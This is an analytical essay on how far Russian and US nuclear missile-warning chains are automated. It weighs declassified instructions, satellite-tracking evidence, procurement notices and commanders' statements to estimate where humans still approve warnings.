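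The experiments only partly support this, because everyone who read the automated threat also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A government that suspected a bluff would have less reason to give way. The scenario also concerned Russian aggression against Estonia, whereas Perimeter is for retaliation after a nuclear attack on Russia, and most people would believe that threat without any automation.

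A state could get around the problem of bluffing by letting its rivals find hints for themselves. iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* reports that experts think the Russian defence ministry deliberately published its tenders for the bunker so that the West would notice. Routine purchasing would have left the same records, so the tenders are weak evidence of a plan. But the possibility that a hint was left on purpose makes it weaker evidence of an automatic mode. Suppose a state with a working automatic mode would hint at having one 60 percent of the time, and a state without one would do so 50 percent of the time. A hint would then multiply the odds of an automatic mode by only 1.2.

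### Satellites, radars and doctrine

Russia is more open about what its sensors can do. Its present satellites, called Tundra, belong to a system named EKS or Kupol. The defence ministry has said the system will eventually have ten satellites. Hendrickx notes in *EKS* that their developer, Kometa, has released a picture and several drawings, and judges the project less secret than many other Russian military space programmes. The Washington think tank CSIS quotes Colonel General Alexander Goloyko as promising that new Voronezh radars, with a range of 6,000 kilometres, will provide "continuous radar monitoring" of every direction from which missiles might come. None of these disclosures explains how a detection becomes a warning.

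Militarnyi's *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*, citing a Swedish defence institute, says that Moscow rarely reports when satellites go out of service, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. Podvig tracks the satellites' orbits on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025). A March 2025 post counted three working Tundra satellites, down from four in January 2024, and warned that coverage might be unreliable. By December, a second post had reduced the count to perhaps one, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections.

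Podvig soon had doubts about this conclusion. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), in a post of 1 January, explains that a lack of orbit corrections had been a good indicator of failure in the older Oko satellites, whose sideways view required precise orbits. Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth, so they can drift further and still work. Jonathan McDowell, who also tracks satellites, found that the high points of four satellites' orbits had stayed over roughly the same longitudes. Scott Tilley noticed that all four had begun shifting west together around September 2025, which looked like a planned move, and he picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig found these arguments fairly convincing but still thought the lack of regular manoeuvres might indicate a problem.

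The correction also casts doubt on the earlier count of three. Podvig had listed Cosmos-2546 as out of service since late 2024, but it is one of the four satellites McDowell found roughly in place. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* page now says four satellites may be operational. It estimates that four could watch all potential launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take the full ten. The site's blog archive lists no newer assessment of the satellites.

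The radar network is easier to count because radars are large buildings that show up in satellite photographs, although a photograph can't show whether a radar is switched on. The same status page lists eleven operational Voronezh radars at eight sites, along with several older types. Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. The status page lists them as operational, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) says in an August post that it is not known whether they have resumed work.

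Russian doctrine also does not specify how much machines contribute to the decision. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added the massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads the wording as clearly allowing launch on warning, but adds that it may be meant mainly to keep attackers uncertain and that the practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating has probably not changed. The doctrine does not specify who judges the data to be reliable. An officer could make that judgment, or software could, as Petrov's computer did in 1983.

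The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) describes Russian nuclear use as subject to the decision of the top political and military leadership. That description would fit whether the president personally ordered each launch or had switched on an automatic mode an hour earlier. Podvig thinks automation is more dangerous when Russia is assessing a warning and issuing the preliminary command than in a reserve bunker after the explosions have begun.

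The number of satellites and radars is weak evidence of how automated Russia's warning network is. Satellite data go to Serpukhov-15, where Petrov worked, and to a second centre near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, then to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. An officer at Serpukhov-15 might have to approve each warning, or software might forward it, whether Russia has four satellites or ten. Poor coverage could lead commanders to demand more human checking, because fewer sensors could confirm an alarm, or to automate, because late detection would leave less time. Podvig points out that Russia relies on its satellites less than the United States does, which makes their number an even weaker guide.

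Tundra satellites apparently look down at clouds and reflected sunlight, so their software must filter out far more clutter than Oko's did to detect a missile. Machines therefore probably do at least as much of the detection as they did in 1983, though an officer may still have to approve every warning.

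## The United States missile-warning instruction released in 2018

US Strategic Command issued Strategic Command Instruction 534-16, "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations", on 26 September 2011 (NUDET is military shorthand for a nuclear detonation). It wrote the instruction for its own warning crews, who needed to know what counts as a missile event, which messages to send and whom to call. Russian officers, by contrast, describe Perimeter to an audience that includes Russia's enemies. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy of the 111-page instruction under the Freedom of Information Act on 5 November 2018.

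Hayes (2026), the institute's director, quotes the instruction at length, with page numbers, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Other military documents support the quotations. A U.S. Air Force instruction for the 21st Space Wing cites 534-16 by number, which suggests that warning units were using it. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive on regional warning, contains several of the same paragraphs almost word for word. U.S. Strategic Command's *FOIA Library* lists this older directive as posted in September 2014, so its release was official too.

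As an internal order, the instruction is good evidence of procedure. Officers weren't writing it to impress the public, and misstating who releases a warning would have confused their own crews. But the instruction records what commanders wanted crews to do, and crews may do something else.

### Regional and strategic warning

The instruction covers two warning systems that share satellites. The Theater Event System warns forces in a region, such as the Middle East, of missiles that threaten them. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA) warns the president, the Canadian government and other senior users. The Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado serves both, sending regional data over one network and strategic data over the other. In 2011 the Army also had detachments in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly and could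 pass it to local forces.

Regional and strategic missile warning have different standards. Because short-range missiles arrive quickly, regional commanders had adopted a strategy called "assured warning", which prioritizes the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result. Strategic missile warning must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, because there is "little room for error".

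No detection threshold can meet the strategic standard without missing real missiles. Strategic warning usually has more time, as well as radars that can check what the satellites report, but a short-range missile may land before anyone can use either advantage.

Strategic Command knew about this limit. The instruction says the trade-off between performing a warning role well and producing anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Paul Davis, who reviewed Hayes's analysis before publication, noticed how often the instruction still insists on unambiguous information. Hayes thinks that designing a system around unambiguous information is probably misleading, if not delusional. "Unambiguous" may refer partly to the message, which should leave no doubt about what the sensors detected, even if the event itself remains uncertain.

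### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means processing the data to determine which events threaten US interests, based on their location or direction. Notification means sending the results to command centres by voice or from computer to computer.

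The sentence most relevant to automation describes what could happen when noise or a satellite is mistaken for a missile event: "the sensor system and or operator could generate and release a notification". Taken literally, this covers a system acting alone, an operator acting alone, and both acting together. An officer who knew that a person had to approve every notification would have been less likely to write it that way. However, "could" describes what might happen, not what is authorised, and the same sentence covers satellites, radars and nuclear-explosion detectors, which may work differently. The sentence is therefore modest evidence that at least one kind of sensor system could send a notification by itself in 2011.

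A warning is also released in more than one step. A sensor site reports to a command centre, which may then alert national leaders. Software could control the first step while a person controls the second, as may have happened in the Soviet Union in 1983.

Telling a harmless launch from an attack depends partly on information that sensors cannot supply. The instruction treats planned US and Canadian launches as domestic events and sorts them in advance by whether sensors will probably detect them and whether crews might have to report them. It places research rockets in a category whose detection is "not expected but possible". A computer can calculate such a rocket's course, but crews can recognise the rocket only if someone has already entered its launch in a schedule. The Russian operators who could not identify the Norwegian rocket in 1995 lacked this kind of information.

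### Two-action release

The instruction is most precise about how operators release regional warnings. To prevent accidental releases in peacetime, an operator in the Theater Event System must take two separate actions to send a missile event message, such as entering the release command twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action.

This procedure differs from the two-person rule because one operator can perform both actions, as Hayes points out. A second press can catch an accidental first press, but it won't stop an operator who believes a false track is real. Hayes describes the procedure as a way to avoid sharing a detection before anyone has validated it, but the text he quotes does not go that far. Checking validity is a separate duty under the 2004 directive, which requires a review of each report before its release across the tactical networks.

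An operator must still act to release the message in wartime, even though a single action is allowed, so regional release stays at level 5 or below on Sheridan and Verplank's scale in both peace and war. The definition of a missed event supports this. "Mission failure" means that a real missile met the release criteria but no operator released the message. If the operator does nothing, the message does not go out, whereas at level 6 it would.

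Under the same definition, failing to report a missile is a mission failure, while a false report calls for a cancellation message. Crews therefore had more reason to fear missing a missile than reporting a false one, and an operator in doubt had good reason to send a report.

### Why the rule does not settle strategic release

The United States requires a human action where it tolerates false alarms, so readers may infer that it also requires a person to release strategic warnings, where it does not tolerate them. Hayes invites this inference in his conclusion by listing two-action release alongside dual phenomenology as one of Strategic Command's checks against error, although he notes that regional centres may drop the second action.

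The two-action rule applies only to elements of the Theater Event System, which the instruction states "is not part of the ITW/AA system". The rule appeared in a 2004 directive on regional warning, which refers readers to a separate June 2000 document for ITW/AA procedures. None of the passages Hayes quotes extends the rule to strategic messages.

The argument also leaves out where the messages go. A regional warning goes straight to forces that will take shelter, so the operator at the console may be the last person who can stop it, whereas a strategic report goes to people who assess it before anyone alerts the president. Strategic Command could therefore let computers send sensor data immediately and leave human judgment for later in the chain. NSSA's *Command and Control (C2) and Data Handling*, part of a US military space road map from 1997–98, describes a network that would suit this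 approach, in which radars and satellites sent messages over several paths to warning centres in Colorado and Nebraska and to "forward users". The page does not indicate whether operators approved those messages first.

Some evidence, however, makes it somewhat more likely that humans release strategic reports. The Mission Control Station is part of the Theater Event System and also serves the strategic system, and the 2004 directive includes procedures for reporting strategic-class missiles on the regional network. The same operators might well use the same release procedure for both networks.

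A calculation with invented figures shows that these clues are weak evidence. Hypothesis A is that software can send a strategic report from a sensor site without approval, and hypothesis B is that an operator must approve it. Suppose the chance of finding a two-action rule for regional warnings is 60 percent under A and 80 percent under B, and the chance of finding the phrase "sensor system and or operator" is 60 percent under A and 30 percent under B. The likelihood ratios of A to B are 0.75 and 2, which multiply to 1.5. An analyst who started with even odds would then give A a probability of 60 percent.

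The warning that the Buckley crew telephoned in January 2020 was also regional, so it does not settle the question either. GAO's 1981 statement that NORAD's commander released all outgoing warning messages is more direct evidence about strategic warning, but it is much older and concerns messages leaving NORAD rather than reports from the sensor sites.

### Voice reports and corrections

Regional warnings go out by voice and data link. The site that first detects a launch opens a "First Detect First Report" conference and announces whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country of origin and, if the regional command wants them, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center, which was at Cheyenne Mountain in 2004, then takes over. According to the script in the 2004 directive, it asks the other sites to agree, give any details that differ, or state that they have nothing to report.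 It then reads out a summary and checks that the main recipients have heard it.

People therefore compare several readings only after the first report has gone out. The centre receives this report at the same time as the regional users and must then determine whether it is real. Its staff must give users a "worst case" and identify any information they know to be false. Like Petrov's telephone call, the conference can correct a false alarm only after it has reached other people. Some users may also miss the correction, since crews should expect some of them not to answer during real events.

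Senior officers have separate conferences. Under the 2004 directive, Cheyenne Mountain asked the Pentagon's command centre to start a Missile Event Conference while the regional conference was still under way. The Missile Event Conference alerted senior authorities to potentially threatening events, and the regional sites had no role in it. The 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. Hayes knows of no public figures comparable to Marsh's conference counts from the 1980s. He cites only a 2025 video, according to which crews at Buckley see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift.

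The instruction also tells crews how to handle their own errors. A site that sends a false report must transmit a cancellation and announce it on the conference. If a site reports one missile under two track numbers, which could make one launch look like two, it must cancel one of them. When a system fault keeps producing errors, the crew can disable the equipment that sends out warnings until the fault is fixed.

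The 2004 document defined a false report as one that did not meet the release criteria and described an event that had not occurred. By 2011, either condition was enough. Under the older definition, a report caused by reflected sunlight, like Petrov's alarm, would not have counted as false if it met every release criterion. The change may only correct careless drafting, but it would affect any comparison of official error counts from before and after.

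An operator can also wrongly report a regional missile as a "combined early warning" event, or the reverse. According to the instruction, correct classification is critical because it prompts certain actions at the strategic level, so a regional mistake could carry over into the strategic system. Hayes has a broader worry that a more centralised system could transmit and amplify local errors within minutes. In the 1980s, he writes, specialists took comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which they expected to contain such errors.

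### Automatic steps and the second sensor

The passages Hayes quotes describe few steps as automatic, and most of these are routine. The satellite system calculates, in real time, the faintest missile it could detect in a given area. A communications processor tracks and logs messages. Reports travel over both a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the processor deletes the second copy to arrive so that the system does not count one report as two.

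Computers also combine data from different sensors. NSSA's *Command Center Processing and Display System Replacement (CCPDS-R)* describes a late-1990s system that correlated and fused satellite and radar data at the warning centres. One fault in such a shared computer could affect both kinds of data.

The instruction offers less evidence about dual phenomenology than Hayes's summary suggests. He writes that Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology to determine an event's threat level, but the passage he quotes defines "warning coverage", which measures how well the system can detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared and radar. Each type of sensor receives a green rating if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow for 25 to 74.9 percent, and red for less. The ratings show officers whether a second kind of sensor is likely to be available, but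 the passage does not require them to wait for it before they telephone the president.

Satellites and radars can both be rated green even when much of an area is covered by only one of them. If each covers 75 percent of the area, the overlap could be as little as 50 percent, and crews might have only one kind of sensor for the other half.

Regional warning uses a different measure, called stereo coverage, in which two infrared sensors observe an area from different angles. An area can be rated green only if it has complete stereo coverage. Two views help locate a launch and may expose a reflection that only one satellite can see. However, both sensors detect infrared, so stereo coverage is not dual phenomenology.

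### The steps on the four-function model

The human role is clearest in attack assessment. The instruction makes NORAD's commander responsible for assessing attacks on North America, and other commanders responsible for assessing attacks in their own regions. Strategic Command's commander takes over if one of them cannot provide an assessment. Commanders must also assess each nuclear explosion separately, even after judging earlier ones to be real.

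The levels in the table are estimates. They combine the instruction's wording with what other sources report about the shared satellites.

| Step | Function | Regional warning | Strategic warning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Acquiring | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 | Both use the same satellites, which filter their data automatically |
| Discrimination | Analysing | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | "Analytical processing", with no person or machine named |
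| Release by a sensor site | Choosing and acting | 5 or lower | Unknown | The two-action rule covers only regional elements |
| Deletion of duplicate messages | Acting | Unknown | 8 | The processor acts alone and keeps a log |
| Verification or attack assessment | Analysing and choosing | 4 or lower, after release | 4 or lower | Named centres and commanders make the judgment |

The level for strategic release is unknown, which is a large gap in the table. At level 5, an operator at the sensor site could stop a false report before it reached a command centre, but at level 7 the first person able to question it might be an officer at the command centre who was already seeing an apparent attack on the screen.

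### The meaning of "walkers"

Hayes finds an additional human check in the instruction. He thinks the "walkers" it mentions are probably officers who move between consoles, collecting information and noticing discrepancies that computers and specialised staff might miss. He also suggests they might carry warnings if the main systems failed, and lists their likely use among Strategic Command's safeguards.

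The word has an older meaning in missile warning. In the 1970s, operators of the Defense Support Program satellites discovered that their sensors could detect Soviet Backfire bombers using afterburners. The bombers moved across the sensors' view much more slowly than ballistic missiles, so they became known as "Slow Walkers", according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 3)*. The label later covered anti-ship missiles too, and the US Navy developed a Slow Walker Reporting System to warn its ships. Richelson (2013), in *Space-Based Early Warning*, adds that a related programme, Fast Walker, used infrared signals reflecting off spacecraft.

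Strategic Command was still using the term in this sense in 2004. Its regional directive expands "SW" as "Slow Walker" and includes "Walker" in a list of message types, next to messages about explosions and fires. A redaction covers part of the list in the corresponding sentence of the 2011 instruction, and the missing words probably include the same term.

Other evidence also favours the older meaning. Richelson writes that the Army's regional ground stations, which belong to the Theater Event System, went to Europe and Asia as part of the Slow Walker programme. Hayes quotes no sentence in which the instruction calls a member of staff a walker. He quotes the definition of "voice tell" to support the idea that walkers would carry messages, but that term means reporting by voice from sensor units to the warning centre when data lines or computers fail. Those units are at other sites, sometimes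 on other continents, so somebody walking between consoles couldn't deliver their reports.

The walkers in these documents are therefore almost certainly moving heat sources. The term is not evidence that Strategic Command had supervisors walk around a warning centre and compare screens as a formal safeguard, though supervisors may well do this.

### Redactions, guesses and age

A redaction can show that an official considered a passage sensitive, but not what the passage contained. When the Pentagon released the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016), it said in the covering letter that some of the deleted information was still properly classified. Strategic Command would have reason to classify its strategic release procedure whether an operator or a computer sent the message. A blank in that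 part of the instruction would therefore be about equally likely in either case, and would provide little evidence of automation.

Under the instruction, if both main stations lost the ability to process strategic warnings, a backup would follow preset "release rules" and timelines for voice reports. The details of how the backup would work are redacted, and the readable text does not specify whether a person or software applies the release rules.

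Other sources can sometimes fill gaps in the released copy. The copy omits the location of a Pacific relay station, but researchers have identified the site on Guam and followed the construction of its antenna domes in satellite photographs since November 2024. It also omits ten performance measures. Hayes suggests that these include the delay between detection and delivery and the time needed to obtain a second kind of sensor data. His guess is reasonable, but he puts it in square brackets inside a quotation, where a reader could mistake it for official text.

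The instruction is old, so it is limited evidence of present practice. Hayes acknowledges that Strategic Command may have replaced it and modernised much of the equipment. The two-action rule hardly changed between 2004 and 2011, and the Buckley crew still released a regional warning by hand in 2020. Human release of regional warnings therefore lasted at least 16 years and may well continue. The number of button presses now required is harder to know, because a site commander can change it in a crisis. Hayes was writing during a war between the United States and Iran, when commanders could have allowed single-action release without outsiders finding out.

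The different standards for regional and strategic warning probably still apply too, since they follow from flight times and the consequences of a false alarm. The descriptions of computers are more likely to be out of date. The Space Force accepted a new mobile ground system for missile warning in 2025 that the instruction does not mention, and newer software may have changed who or what performs the steps between detection and assessment.

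## United States modernisation contracts and artificial intelligence

The US military is replacing much of the software used between detection and assessment, and must request funding and seek bids to do so. This process produces budget requests, solicitations (invitations for companies to offer a product), contract notices and press releases. These records are newer than the 2011 instruction but less informative about procedure, because the officials and companies that wrote them were trying to buy or sell something and had little reason to explain what a duty officer does.

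A project normally starts as a request and becomes a prototype. If the prototype works, the military grants operational acceptance, which is formal approval for real-world use. The table shows how far four projects appear to have got by early December 2026.

| Project | Function that machines would perform | Stage | Human step in the public texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE processing software | Finding and tracking missiles in satellite data | In use for regional warning, planned for strategic warning | Operators receive better information; release not covered |
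| Machine learning for false tracks | Removing false tracks before operators see them | Prototype, with no public sign of acceptance | The operator makes "the final decision" |
| Digital overhaul of eight radars | Processing signals and data | Budget request and search for vendors | None |
| Defense Innovation Unit search | Combining data, classifying threats, issuing alerts | Request | Optional |

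### Ground software for the infrared satellites

Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the new ground system for American missile-warning satellites. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, a 2025 feature from the Space Force's press office, Sodders lists its four parts: the computers and their basic software, the programs that process satellite data, a system for controlling the satellites, and the ground stations.

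The processing programs matter most for the automation of warning. The control system steers satellites and has nothing to do with launching missiles, although its official name includes "command and control". Anyone who searches contract records for that phrase near "strategic missile warning" will find this project and could easily misread its purpose. BAE Systems won a $151 million contract for a prototype in March 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected completion date.

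The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the processing software on 23 September 2025, and three organisations described it differently. Space Operations Command, whose crews use the software, called it "more automated with OPIR sensors" (OPIR, or overhead persistent infrared, is the military's term for this kind of satellite sensing). Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, promised better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster threat detection, but did not mention AI. The developer, SciTec (2025), announced "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said this had made the system much more sensitive.

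The software probably does contain some machine learning, because SciTec's customer already had the product and could check the company's description of it. The phrase "throughout the stack" is less reliable, since marketers could use it for a few small trained components. SciTec also had a reason to impress investors, having announced ten days earlier that Firefly Aerospace intended to buy it. Space Systems Command did not mention AI, which is slight evidence against a large role for it, because the command had eagerly publicised machine learning in another project.

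None of the three announcements identifies who releases a warning. "More automated with OPIR sensors" most likely refers to how the software takes in satellite data, a step that was already at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Readers of the announcements could also overestimate how widely crews use the software. The 11th squadron's work is mainly regional. According to Sodders, FORGE was to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has the round-the-clock "no-fail" mission, by early 2027. Yet DefenseScoop (2025) had reported in March that FORGE technology was operational at the 2nd, 8th and 11th squadrons. That report was about the computers and basic software, which a squadron can use before the new processing programs are running. "Operational" was probably accurate in both cases, but it doesn't show that FORGE was detecting missiles for the strategic mission.

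More automation in the early steps is hard to avoid. The Space Force plans large numbers of satellites in lower orbits, partly to follow hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre and are harder to track than ordinary warheads. These satellites would produce more data than people could inspect. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who managed FORGE, told Sodders that the old system could not process that much data by itself.

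The plan to add radar data is riskier. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, another FORGE manager, said that the software could match a satellite detection with information from ground radars, which might help crews confirm a launch sooner. But both kinds of evidence used in dual phenomenology would then pass through one program, and a single fault could affect both. FORGE would be less dangerous if radar data also reached the warning centres by a separate path, like the direct feeds that exposed NORAD's false counts in 1980, but the public descriptions do not cover whether it would.

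Any description of FORGE will also soon be out of date. Groller said it was hard to define "done" for a system designed to keep taking in new data, and SciTec promised four more major deliveries within two years. FORGE's data sources also change. The 2025 feature lists the Defense Support Program among them, but Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the program's last two satellites were retired in September 2026.

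### Software that discards false tracks

A track is a series of detections that a computer has joined into one apparent path. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes an attempt to remove false tracks with machine learning. Anita McCorvey, a Space Force civil servant, and her team proposed the project in an internal competition and won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget. The software would use dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify the event as genuine or false in real time. In January 2024 C4ISRNET reported that Northrop Grumman was developing the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that followed the Defense Support Program.

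McCorvey's team counted more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A study of more than 100,000 recorded tracks found that the software could remove 80 percent of the false alarms without discarding a real event. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a potential missile event appears every six or seven minutes and that about five a month are real. With the software, one would appear every 33 minutes, with about 240 false alarms for each real event. Operators would have five times as long to examine each one, so the software could strengthen the human check on false alarms.

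The two counts are hard to reconcile with other evidence. According to the 2025 video that Hayes cites, Buckley crews see at least six missiles even on a quiet shift, which would be 180 a month with only one shift a day. Perhaps the proposal used "real event" in a narrower sense, or the ratio of 1,200 to one applied to an earlier stage of filtering than the monthly total. Either way, outsiders do not know how many tracks the 80 percent applies to.

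The strength of the evidence that the software discarded no real events depends on how many real events the study included. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, only about 83 of 100,000 tracks were real. Software that missed none of those 83 could still have a miss rate of up to 3.5 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. If half the tracks were real, the upper limit would be about 0.006 percent. Both calculations assume that future missiles resemble past ones, and software trained on old logs might do worse with a new type of weapon.

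McCorvey wanted to reduce what operators had to read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". This is one of the clearest references to a human step in the procurement material, but it covers only the tracks that operators see. If the software deletes a track before it reaches the screen, as the proposal implies, it has made the final decision about that track. Operators could still catch a false alarm that the software let through, but not a real missile whose track it had deleted. Rejection would be automated at level 8 or 9, unless the software still displayed rejected tracks at a lower priority.

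The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, expected crews to start using it that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced either step. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described the software as something Northrop was developing in 2024. If the Space Force would announce such an acceptance half the time, the lack of an announcement is twice as likely if the project stalled as if it succeeded. That makes failure or delay somewhat more probable, but it remains quite possible that the software is in use without an announcement or that FORGE has taken over the same job.

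### Eight radars and the word "semi-automated"

The Space Force also plans to convert eight old radars from analogue to digital operation, including the five Upgraded Early Warning Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* describes a notice of 7 May 2026 under which contractors would replace everything from antenna parts to data processors. The service requested $128 million for fiscal 2027 and projected another $654 million through 2031. It expects to hold a preliminary design review in 2027, work on up to four sites first, and start on the others in fiscal 2030.

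The project's name and budget don't show that it will automate anything new. Digital equipment can do exactly what analogue equipment did and leave every decision with the same person. Modern processors would make it easier to add machine learning later, but the reported plans don't mention AI or operators.

The schedule is also uncertain. The overhaul uses middle tier acquisition, a fast-track route meant to produce results within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that some programmes were ending without anything forces could field. Those figures are only a rough guide to this project's chances, because digital radar parts may be more mature than most.

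One description of these radars now circulates more widely. Agahi writes that existing early-warning systems use "semi-automated technologies" to detect and track possible launches, and links this to the Space Force's fact sheet on the Upgraded Early Warning Radars. The fact sheet covers only that family of radars and no satellites, and it uses "semi-automatic" to describe their operation as a whole, including the work of the staff. Agahi applies "semi-automated" to detection and tracking, which computers mostly perform, so the term probably understates how automated those two steps are. Her statement that people still interpret the information and assess threats is better supported, at least for these radars.

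The fact sheet is also dated October 2020, and some of it may be older. It counts three radars that the upgrade programme had modified for missile defence, whereas the 2026 plan lists five upgraded radars. The U.S. Space Force does not explain in the fact sheet when the final check takes place. Computers relay the radar's information to Colorado Springs and to missile-defence users, possibly before anyone has checked it. Release is at level 5 or lower if the check comes before transmission, and at level 7 if it comes afterwards.

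### One solicitation, line by line

The Defense Innovation Unit is the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. In 2026 it asked them for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, with replies due by 24 September. The seven passages in the table come from the unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*.

| Passage | What it supports | What it leaves open |
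|---|---|---|
| The department is "looking for AI-based software tools" | The project is at the request stage | Whether anyone will deliver a usable product |
| "Existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" | Some software already attempts this | Which tools, and whether missile-warning crews use them |
| The product must fuse satellite imagery, video, "radar and sensor feeds" and classified reports | Machines would acquire and analyse information | Whether the feeds include those used for nuclear warning |
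| It should find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" | An analyst could not repeat the work by hand | How anyone would notice a wrong answer in time |
| It must supply "machine-to-machine" connections for automated command and control | Other machines could act on the results before a person reads them | Which actions they could take |
| Results must appear within 5 seconds of the data's arrival, ideally 2 | People would have no realistic chance to review results before display | How long they would have afterwards |
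| Alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows" | The product must be able to work at level 5 or lower, at level 6, and at level 7 or higher | Who would choose the level, and for which alerts |

The last passage is the most informative about automation. The buyer wants a product that can work with or without human approval, so the level of automation would be a setting that commanders could change. They could require approval in peacetime and drop it in a crisis, much as they may relax the two-action rule for regional warnings. A purchase would show only that the product had an automatic setting, not whether commanders used it.

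The solicitation provides some protection against blind trust by requiring confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. These would help an analyst who had time to read them, but a machine that received the output automatically might use only the confidence score.

The "massive streams" of data in the description normally amount to 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly one high-definition video stream, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. At the normal rate, the software could hardly be receiving raw data from many sensors. It would more likely receive tracks and reports that other computers had already processed, and would inherit any mistakes in them.

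The connection with nuclear warning is indirect. The solicitation describes "space and missile threats" but does not mention nuclear forces, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links it to missile defence, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports on Pentagon slides that gave AI a central role in President Trump's planned missile shield, including faster detection and tracking. The case for automatic action is stronger in missile defence, because a wasted interceptor does much less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. But the Upgraded Early Warning Radars supply data for both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software bought for missile defence could affect the data used for nuclear warning.

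Later stages of the project may be harder to follow because, if a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a much larger production contract without another competition. The first solicitation could therefore remain the most detailed public document about the project.

### Commanders and a workshop

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising NC3. Saltini and colleagues summarise the uses he gave as collecting and processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. In November 2024 he had said that AI could search large streams of surveillance data and give commanders a single picture much faster than older methods.

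Cotton stressed that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use, which leaves open how much software would do in the earlier steps. He was also asking Congress to support modernisation, so his testimony is better evidence of what Strategic Command wanted than of the systems its crews already had.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a one-day workshop of 30 specialists, including people from the executive branch and Congress, held in February 2025. They broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

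The strength of this apparent confirmation from insiders depends largely on how AI is defined. The report's example is "classic AI", meaning rules written by programmers, which the United States uses to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. The report says only that the military is "likely exploring" machine learning. A background paper in the same report says that AI in NC3 generally means systems that learn from data, which would exclude the report's own example. The finding, which names no particular system, is therefore good evidence of automation in early warning, which earlier records already showed, but weak evidence of machine learning there.

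The participants thought that much of the American network was too old to run AI immediately, and they knew of no official guidance or metrics for deciding where to add it. They considered early warning one of the lower-stakes uses. This seems at odds with their conclusion that AI is safer when people can check its output without time pressure, because an officer has only minutes to judge a missile warning.

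### A contract for predicting launches

The New Republic's 2026 article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws a more alarming conclusion from contract records and commanders' statements. It argues that the kind of AI used in the war against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal, and that the greatest danger lies "left of launch", in efforts to predict and prevent an enemy's launch. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. According to the article, the company also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

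The contract supports part of this argument by showing that the Air Force will pay for predictions. A leader who expects a launch might read an ambiguous warning as confirmation. But the contract's description, as quoted, mentions neither nuclear command nor missile warning. A prediction also comes before the warning chain begins, because no sensor has yet detected a missile. The contract is therefore not evidence that an AI system has replaced a step between detection and assessment.

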